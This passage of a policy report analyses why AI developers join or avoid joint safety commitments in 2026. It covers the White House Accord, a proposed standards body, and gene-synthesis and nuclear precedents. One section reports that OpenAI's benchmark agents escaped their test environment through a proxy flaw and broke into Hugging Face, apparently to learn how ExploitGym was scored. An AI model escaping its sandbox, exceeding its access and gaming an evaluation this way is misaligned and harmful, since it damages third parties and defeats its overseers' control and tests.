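Companies rarely say they signed to attract staff, so the effect on recruitment is harder to document. Some researchers do care about safety, as the July 2026 statement by employees of the leading developers shows. But a start-up can appeal to them without making a joint promise. Safe Superintelligence did so in its launch announcement, which invited engineers to join a company devoted to a single safe product.

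That announcement also helps to explain why the company may see little need for shared terms. The company said its business model kept safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and it planned no other product before superintelligence. If this is true, a pact to resist those pressures would help it less. But its rivals can't rely on the claim, because if investors lose patience, the company could change its plans without breaking any agreement.

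Thinking Machines made its own promises when it launched in February 2025. It said it would prevent misuse of the models it released, share its methods for building safe systems, and help outside researchers by publishing code, data and model specifications. Its first product, released that October, let customers adapt other companies' open models, so terms about developers testing their own frontier models would have had little to apply to at that point.

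Cost is another reason to stay out, and the fixed part of it falls most heavily on small companies. Much of it comes later, however. Let g be the value of joining to a start-up, k the immediate cost, m the extra cost if it reaches the frontier and the demanding terms begin to apply, and π the chance that it does. Joining pays when

g > k + πm.

Suppose g is $5 million, k is $2 million and m is $40 million. A start-up with a 5% chance of reaching the frontier expects to pay $4 million, which is less than g, so it signs. If its chance rises to 10%, the expected cost is $6 million and it stays out. Companies are therefore easier to bring in while they are still far from the frontier.

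But a start-up that can leave without penalty when the demanding terms start to apply will ignore m and sign whenever g is greater than k, even if it doesn't intend to comply later. The Seoul and Paris pledges are close to this case. Requiring six months' notice and a public explanation would make leaving harder and a signature more informative, though some companies would then not sign.

Having no part in the drafting can also discourage developers from joining, but it hasn't stopped every critic. Cohere signed the White House commitments, the Seoul text, the EU code and the Paris Call, although its chief executive still objects to the leading companies setting the rules. A government or the European Commission was at least formally in charge of all four processes, which suggests that Cohere objects mainly to who runs the process rather than to shared duties.

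### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Companies that dislike the leaders' terms can also write their own. The Open Secure AI Alliance started on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The alliance had about two dozen founding members and more than 120 members a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It is very unlikely to have examined each applicant's track record while growing that fast.

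The members include Nvidia, Intel, Cisco, Adobe, Visa and BlackRock. Many sell security products or use AI in their business, and they are more likely to be harmed by a rogue agent than to train one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hadn't joined by early August.

Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face, Red Hat and the security company CrowdStrike led the drafting of the Alliance's first guidelines, a proposal called Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members could confidentially report security incidents, misbehavior by agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyze the reports, warn anyone affected and point out safeguards that keep failing at different companies. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published the draft on GitHub for comment, so a start-up could suggest changes without an invitation from a larger competitor.

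The draft overlaps with what the leading companies have already accepted. Members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other about flaws and threats, and the Paris signatories promised to share information on serious incidents. Some companies have ties to both groups. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum and have given software to the Alliance, and Hugging Face and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. The two groups disagree more about who should write the guidelines and how open the models should be than about whether companies should report accidents.

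SAFE might be a good place for an unknown company to start building a track record. Reporting a near miss is a sign of honesty because the company discloses, to its own disadvantage, an event that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so a young company would have more chances to report one. But the reports are confidential, so competitors outside the Alliance couldn't give the company credit for them unless the Alliance published, say, how many reports each member had made.

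SAFE would also do nothing to slow a race. As proposed in August, it covered what happens after something goes wrong and set no conditions for training or releasing a model. A company could report every incident promptly and still release a dangerous model early, so its rivals would need a separate agreement to prevent that.

### How to tell whether joining changed anything

A before-and-after comparison works badly for a newcomer because the company has little history from before it signed. Mistral was 13 months old when it signed in Seoul. Any later improvement could be due to the signature, or to the company hiring its first safety staff, as it might have done anyway.

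Judging by the timing, joint commitments probably led xAI to write its safety framework, but they had much less visible effect on how it released Grok 4. xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul deadline expired. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI missed its own three-month deadline for a revised version. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at rival companies publicly criticized. xAI published the revised framework in August, three weeks after accepting the EU code's safety chapter.

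DeepSeek's case is ambiguous in another way. DeepSeek published its original report on R1 a month after signing the Chinese commitments, and the report contained almost nothing about safety. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025 contained more, including safety tests. DeepSeek may have added this material because it was starting to honor its promise of openness, or only because *Nature*'s reviewers had asked for more information on safety.

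The best evidence would come from duties that a young company would perform only because it had signed. The Paris Call has one that is easy to count, since signatories are to publish evaluation results in a common format and put them in a public repository. Researchers could compare young signatories with non-signatories of similar age and capability, and see who has contributed after a year. They would need to interpret the results carefully because the numbers would be small. If four of five signatories and one of five non-signatories had published, a gap at least that large in the signatories' favor would still occur about 10% of the time if signing made no difference.

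The promise to be able to shut a model down would be a more demanding test. An evaluator could arrive unannounced, ask Mistral or Cohere to stop a training run or an internal agent, and time how long it took. Repeating this at a company that hadn't signed would show whether signatories were better prepared. If a newcomer had dated engineering records showing that it built a working shutdown system only after signing, it would have better evidence of its reliability than any young developer in the table has published so far.

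## How the negotiations of 2026 advanced and stalled

In the second half of 2026, the leading American developers discussed a federal regulator with the White House, planned a standards body of their own, and signed an accord with President Trump. The four views suggest different reasons for this. Supporters of legislation expect companies to act when a government presses them, while people who want trust first would look for a common interest the companies had come to recognize. The companies may also have been reacting to a shock in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The order of events helps test these explanations.

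### The plan for a federal regulator

The talks grew out of the government's actions in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models and got OpenAI to change a release. Both companies considered these steps excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. They also could not predict what the government would object to next.

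On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more predictable process in which developers would submit their frontier models to a US-led standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis modeled the body on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the SEC oversees. Industry would fund it, independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would provide oversight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Musk all praised the plan.

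Participation would start as voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The compulsory stage would matter most for companies without a track record. Google wouldn't have to decide whether to trust Safe Superintelligence, because Safe Superintelligence couldn't release a frontier model there without going through the same review. But a review before release could miss models that a company uses only internally, like those behind the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

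A 30-day review would delay each model's release by up to 30 days, but the delays would not add up if the developer kept working on its next model while evaluators examined the last. A company that finished a model every two months would still be at most 30 days behind after three years. ChinaTalk estimated the American lead over China at six to seven months, so a 30-day delay would use up about 15% of it. A cap on computing power would set a developer back further because it would also slow every later model.

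Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and it had reached Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Under the plan, a new agency would report to the SEC, and the AI and financial industries would both get a larger role in setting standards. Both industries could support the agency, Wall Street because it wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks and the developers because they wanted consistent decisions.

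The White House also wanted to keep the American lead over China. On the day Bloomberg's report appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American systems and contributed to a fall in AI-related stocks. Claims Journal reports that officials sped up their work to give the industry more clarity. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser whom Trump still consulted, responded to Kimi K3 by blaming America for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

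The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three experts, called a body modeled on FINRA a reasonable choice but warned that it could fail if nobody settled how it would work. A body that depends on industry money may favor the industry. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public members a majority on its board, though those members can acquire interests of their own. A body with early access to every frontier model would also become a prime target for spies. The article recommended that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". It also called for guaranteed access to models.

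### The attack on Hugging Face

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents exploit real software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports, based on OpenAI's own description, that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained wider access rights and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had concluded might host solutions to the benchmark. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

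The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, Hassabis had published his proposal and Bessent's plan was already with Wiles, so the attack can't explain why talks about a regulator began. The government's interventions in June are a better explanation. The companies asked for a regulator partly because they found the existing government pressure erratic.

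The attack may still have made the companies more willing to agree by showing what could happen if they all continued as before. This is the shared downside that Askell and colleagues describe, and it lowers the trust each company needs in the others. The effect would weaken as the memory faded, so such a shock helps most if the companies have terms ready to sign soon afterwards.

It may also have made OpenAI a less attractive partner. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack. A rival who read this could reasonably trust OpenAI's promises less and also think an agreement had become more urgent.

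### What the employees asked for

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the speed of automated AI research. The statement asks for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, because no company or country can easily slow down alone.

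The signatories included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed, but as an individual and without any promise from his company. Thinking Machines hadn't joined any of the main shared commitments, so his signature suggests that at least one senior person there took the problem of coordination seriously.

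Comments on the statement's website show that the signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the controls should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis. Schulman would rather have the developers design the arrangements themselves before the government steps in, though the statement he signed is addressed to the government.

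The statement's main concern was automated research, which the attack on Hugging Face hadn't demonstrated. One signatory, Dawn Song of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, did connect that concern with cybersecurity, citing evidence that AI agents can find and exploit real flaws. The attack probably got the employees a larger audience, but most of their argument would have been the same without it.

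### Amodei's essay and three different replies

Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, about two months after the attack. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators permanent access, and Anthropic promised to do so whether or not others did. The developers would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the governments of the United States and other democracies. The United States and its allies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

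Amodei listed four possible forms for these international agreements, in order of difficulty. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons, or require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, or agree to slow AI development as a whole. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent. He thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

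This order resembles the advice to start small and has the same weakness, because a government that complies with a ban on biological weapons gives up very little it wants.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay soon after it appeared, but their replies committed them to different things. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said progress would still be rapid with pacing, and accepted that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed readers to his own standards body, as ETV Bharat reports. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August,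 so his support may also have committed Google to less than it would have before.

These replies are decent evidence that the companies had a common interest in doing something, but not that they agreed on what to do. Amodei wanted limits on progress, and Hassabis wanted tests before release. Altman wanted a federal framework of safety standards, though he saw no need to wait for one. A standards body could eventually serve all three aims. Of the proposals, it also required the least from the companies at first, which may help explain why they pursued it.

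Other executives and President Trump saw no need for common terms. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said on 14 September that predictions of human extinction were "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg opposed industry-wide coordination and said each company should make its own products safe. Trump called the warnings "hoaxes".

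### Why the executive order stalled

The White House had by then drafted an executive order on a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but never issued it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says the process stalled after Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang publicly opposed it. Both articles draw on the same report by the technology news site The Information, and their accounts could both be true. Officials who already disliked the order would have found it easier to resist once Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it.

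Congress offered no quick alternative. Duball reports that it moved slowly ahead of the November elections and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles of an earlier House report on AI. Trump also opposed legislation.

According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government did anything more. But Hassabis had designed his plan around federal oversight, which would eventually make the review compulsory for everyone. The companies now had to write an agreement without knowing whether the government would ever enforce it.

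The instruction could have been useful pressure if the government had promised to make a successful agreement compulsory, because the three companies would have known that Meta and any newcomer would have to follow it. Without such a promise, the instruction gave them a reason to talk but did not reduce what a company could gain by breaking an agreement or staying out of it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

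On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body themselves, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

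The Authority is best treated as a proposal that three companies are still working on. The Information and Stan describe only a plan. One news aggregator has described the Authority as already launched, but no reliable report of a launch seems to have appeared by early December.

The Authority's four main functions under the plan would be to support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should fulfill their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its work on existing promises could solve a problem with the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own limit on risk. If the Authority defined what a promise to test for dangerous capabilities requires, a rival could point to a specific failure to keep it. This would also help a new company, which could build a track record against a standard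 that others recognize.

The working group disagrees about whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing center already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex models and would like to add tests to its existing program. Nobody has settled how the two organizations would divide the work. Running its own tests would give the Authority better information, but three competitors would then be responsible for an organization that tests their models and perhaps those of future rivals.

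Membership is also unsettled. The working group doesn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many of the developers of open models, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models qualify. This capability threshold should keep costs low for small companies at first. But a developer that enters later would face a threshold chosen by the companies it is trying to catch up with, and some people in the industry fear that the standards could become a barrier to entry. Gomez's objection would be especially strong here, because no government would have to approve the rules.

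Some possible appointments also raise questions about independence. The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and similar posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. That political mix could help the Authority survive a change of government. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing center. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organizations like her own. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 notes that the companies had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

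The reports don't describe what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. A developer could leave the Authority, but a brokerage has no alternative to FINRA, which can fine it or bar it from the business. Someone who had worked on matters involving the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that new bodies of this kind don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and officials sometimes create them to answer public concern. To show that it was different, the Authority would need a power that the Forum lacks, such as publicly naming members that fail an audit.

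### What the White House Accord asks for

Five days after The Information's report, six executives went to the White House and signed a text with much less demanding terms than a standards body would set. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

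The accord begins by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It lists four measures. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team must check whether the monitoring works, and so must an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee must receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

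None of the four measures specifies when a company should delay a release or stop training. The text lets each company choose its auditor and decide what counts as a problem. An embedded evaluator such as METR could serve as the auditor, so by mid-October Anthropic may already have had most of what the third measure requires. Another company could hire a firm that visits once a year and reads only what the company provides, and could fairly claim to have complied too.

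The text's most specific duty is to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". This duty is probably the clearest effect of the summer's shocks on the text, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The other risks the text names, biological and chemical threats, had been in company safety frameworks for years.

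The wording also leaves a gap for newcomers, because it addresses companies that are "training and deploying frontier models". Safe Superintelligence, which wants to build superintelligence before it sells any other product, could spend years training an extremely capable model without deploying one. On a literal reading, the text would not cover such a company even if the company agreed with all of it. In any case, only the six signatories have accepted the measures.

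Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This may be the most useful term, because trust requires repeated contact and the meetings bring Meta and Nvidia together with the companies planning the Standards Authority. But competition law could limit what they discuss, and the subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown was already under way.

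The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with models that were not used for good. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their public promises.

The table compares the Accord with what the signatories, or their best-known executives, had said in public beforehand.

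| Company | Public position before the Accord | How close the Accord comes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, common standards, limits on the rate of progress | Outside auditor and talks on standards, but no limits |
| OpenAI | Federal safety standards and a regulatory body | Talks on standards, but no regulator |
| Google | Hassabis's tests before release, later compulsory | An audit of controls, but no required test by a common body |
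| xAI | Musk's support for Amodei's essay and Hassabis's plan | The same gaps as for Anthropic and Google |
| Meta | Each company responsible for its own products | Very close |
| Nvidia | Rejection of the gravest warnings and opposition to new regulation | Very close |

Meta and Nvidia seem to have got more of what they wanted than the four companies that had called for common rules or praised them. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei said the risks were "very real" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. He gave up nothing by signing, since the Accord doesn't stop Anthropic from doing more. But the Accord didn't address the competitive pressure he had described 17 days earlier.

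If a legislature later turned the measures into law, it could apply them to every developer and add penalties. It would still have to add limits on training or release, because the measures don't include any.

### The dates agreed in December

The task force that oversees the Accord adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, task force members met representatives of the six signatories and set the first deadlines. The Standard quotes the White House statement.

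| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To have "minimum internal standards" for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates are progress, because it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise with no deadline. They also support the idea that government pressure can work without a law. The companies could have set dates themselves in October or November, but no common deadlines emerged until the administration met with them.

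The wording is weaker than the dates suggest. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum inside each. If each company writes its own, Meta and Anthropic could both meet the deadline with standards that have little in common, which would resemble the old safety frameworks more than a shared commitment. The date for the board meeting is only a target. The standards and the review also have the same deadline, so a committee that meets in late January may be reviewing rules that are only days old.

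None of the deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would lose some reputation and perhaps goodwill at the White House. That goodwill could matter a great deal to companies that depend on the government for export decisions and contracts. But the threat of losing it works only if officials notice the missed deadline and care about it.

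### Principles without signatures

The day after that meeting, King Charles hosted technology executives at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles. Work on them had started in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and continued in confidential discussions organized by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The principles call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). One principle, quoted in The National, is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

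Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the roundtable with the King. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the principles, but neither it nor The National reports that any of them signed. Unless a list of signatories appears, the principles are best regarded as a text that companies helped to write and publicly supported, so a rival accusing one of them of a breach would first have to show that the company had promised to follow the principles.

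Amodei himself had gone to the White House in September, but Anthropic sent its regional policy leader to the palace. George Osborne of OpenAI said at the palace reception that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", which is close to what Amodei had asked for in his essay. This was easy to say because nobody there had to explain what would happen if a competitor didn't slow down.

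The event may matter more because of the British government's plans than because of the text of the principles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would present ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in December, and his government wants to use its own G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The companies that helped with the principles will then have to decide whether to support rules based on them.

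### Why the terms came out weak

One explanation for the Accord's weak terms is that too many parties had to agree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a standards body, and the Accord added xAI, Meta and Nvidia, two of which had opposed common rules. If each company had a 20% chance of rejecting anything beyond responsibility for its own products, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 49% with three companies (1 − 0.8³) and about 74% with six.

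The other explanation is that the Trump administration wanted little from the companies. Trump had dismissed the warnings and opposed legislation, and his officials hadn't given the draft order enough support. Even if all six companies had been willing to accept tests before every release, the White House might not have asked for them.

A simple model shows why the Accord alone can't settle the matter. Give each company a limit s on how strict a text it would sign, from 0 to 10, and let g be the strictest text that the government would support. The agreement can then be no stricter than

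min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, g).

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each accept a 7, xAI a 5, and Meta and Nvidia a 2. The result is 2 whether the government wants a 10 or a 2, so an observer who sees only the final text can't tell which limit mattered. Under the formula, a seventh company would weaken the text only if it would accept less than a 2, so the number of companies isn't the real problem.

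The Paris Call has ten company signatories and includes some terms that the Accord doesn't, such as a way to shut models down and publication of evaluation results in a common format. This is evidence that more parties don't always produce weaker terms. But Meta, Nvidia and the American government were absent from the Call, so the comparison doesn't establish which of the three changed the outcome in September.

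Using the Standards Authority as a test has the same problem. If it opens with strict rules, the reason could be that Meta and Nvidia were not involved or that the White House was not involved. Other events would better distinguish between these explanations.

| Possible event | If reluctant companies held the terms down | If the government wanted little |
|---|---|---|
| The White House negotiates with only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Stricter terms | Terms about as weak as the Accord's |
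| The White House asks the same six companies for compulsory tests before release | Meta or Nvidia refuses | All six accept |
| A more demanding government, perhaps Britain's, asks the same six for a joint text | Terms about as weak as the Accord's | Stricter terms |
| The Standards Authority opens with three founders and strict rules | Expected | Expected |
| The Standards Authority opens with three founders and weak rules | Not expected | Not expected |

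The last row would instead suggest that the companies calling for strict terms weren't ready to accept them. They still had good reasons to call for them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of the attack, and both gained from being seen as responsible. But competition law could also lead to weak rules, so the Authority's founders would deserve some credit if they asked for stricter terms and a government refused to protect them from lawsuits.

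For now, the evidence slightly favors the government explanation. The White House decided whom to invite, and it could have held separate talks with the companies that wanted more. It had also shown in June that it could stop a model within days. But the two explanations overlap. If Zuckerberg and Huang helped to defeat the draft order, reluctant companies had already lowered what the government would ask for before anyone began writing the Accord.

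## What other young industries managed to agree

Other industries have had much longer than frontier AI developers to find out whether companies can agree on commitments before they have a track record. People who want trust first would expect strict terms to come only after years of milder ones, while supporters of legislation would expect strict terms to hold only where the state backed them.

Gene-synthesis companies, American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers all adopted common rules for their own industries. Only gene synthesis and nuclear power were young industries at the time, so the chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers are better evidence about enforcement than about whether young industries can agree.

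### Gene synthesis had two codes in one month

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. Customers enter a sequence on a website and receive the DNA by post, so somebody could order the parts of a deadly virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

By 2010, about 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in an industry that had developed over the previous decade, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some had started checking orders without any agreement. Blue Heron, founded in 2001, checked only its customers' identities until that year's anthrax letters, after which it also began comparing orders with known pathogens.

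Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct in open workshops.

In 2009 the gene synthesis industry split over whether a human expert had to review every order the software flagged. The two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed an automatic check against a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper. Other companies objected that this was weaker than what most of them already did. The two had backed down by September, but they kept meeting other large suppliers in secret.

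The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later, DNA2.0, GENEART, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and their own protocol. Tucker found the two texts remarkably similar. They differed mainly in who would control later changes. The IASB had left the technical details to an expert group that didn't answer directly to the companies, and Blue Heron and GENEART wouldn't accept that.

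Under the IGSC protocol, a company screens the whole sequence of every gene order and the customer who placed it. It must refuse any order for a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. If the screening software finds a partial match, an expert reviews the order and checks the customer more closely. If suspicion remains, the company must refuse the order and tell the FBI or another police force. The company keeps the records for at least eight years.

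The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's (IGSC's) protocol probably prevailed because its members were so large. The five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The IASB offered compliant companies a seal of approval to attract customers, but most customers were already buying from the five. Companies from China and South Korea later joined the IGSC. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from the NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology, cites the IGSC's guidance when describing the industry's.

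When they signed, none of the five had a record of keeping a joint promise about screening. Three had belonged to the failed consortium of 2006, but DNA2.0 and GenScript had not, and the others still accepted them as founders. This is fairly good evidence that competitors can agree on common safety terms without a track record. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on burdensome ones, because Geneart and Blue Heron both told Lok, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, that their screening already differed little from the IASB code.

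The episode also partly confirms what critics of the leading AI companies fear. A few large firms wrote the standard in private, and smaller ones could adopt it but could not vote on changes. But the secret text was about as strict as the open one, so the drafting process reduced the smaller companies' influence more than the public's safety.

Nobody could force a non-member to screen, but buyers applied pressure. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, bought synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the screening guidelines. Carter's *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* later suggested that the US government require the researchers it funds to do the same. In 2024 the American guidance was still voluntary, and companies had no legal duty to report worrying orders, according to NSCEB.

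The agreement survived without penalties partly because companies had little to gain by breaking it. Pathogen sequences made up about 1% of the market, and most of those orders came from legitimate laboratories. Screening was also cheap. Tucker concluded that the companies weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because a supplier that stopped screening would save almost nothing and might lose its best customers.

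That may not last. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that screening takes up a growing share of costs as synthesis gets cheaper. If a gene sells for $1,000 and screening costs $10, a supplier that skips screening can cut its price by 1%. If the gene sells for $50, the supplier can cut its price by 20%. The same companies could then face a prisoner's dilemma, even if the protocol and the people involved stayed the same.

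Screening's effect on safety is hard to measure. By 2010, Blue Heron's system had flagged many pathogen sequences but never a customer with bad intentions. Screening may have deterred such people, or there may have been hardly any. The IASB considered sending its members fake orders for dangerous sequences, which would at least show whether they were screening.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

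American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 (Ellis, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, 2015). On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

The utilities had little history of cooperation to build on. Officials later described each one before the accident as an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, takes that description from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees describes a surprising success for self-regulation. His title fits the industry's situation because another serious accident at one plant might have led the public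 and the government to close them all.

INPO inspects each site every two years. A team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on its findings.

Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which the public never sees. Once a year, INPO's president reads out all the grades in private to the chief executives of the 26 utilities. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though when the commission reported, no site had received one since the late 1980s.

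A low grade also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2010.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant or fine its owner, backs up INPO. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

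The most important test came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response didn't satisfy them. The NRC ordered a shutdown on 31 March 1987. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), the owner's president resigned on 3 February 1988 after INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The NRC then imposed its largest penalty yet on a utility (NRC, 1988).

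INPO took more than eight years to show that it could bring down a utility's management. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry reached its agreement before INPO had a track record, but INPO gained much of its power later.

The 27 months between the first reports and the shutdown order would also be too long a delay to deter many AI companies. If each round is a month and the payoffs are those used earlier for delayed detection, a penalty that arrives after 27 rounds deters only companies with a δ of at least 0.95. A utility that expects to run its plant for 40 years easily meets that condition, but a start-up with enough cash for 18 months does not.

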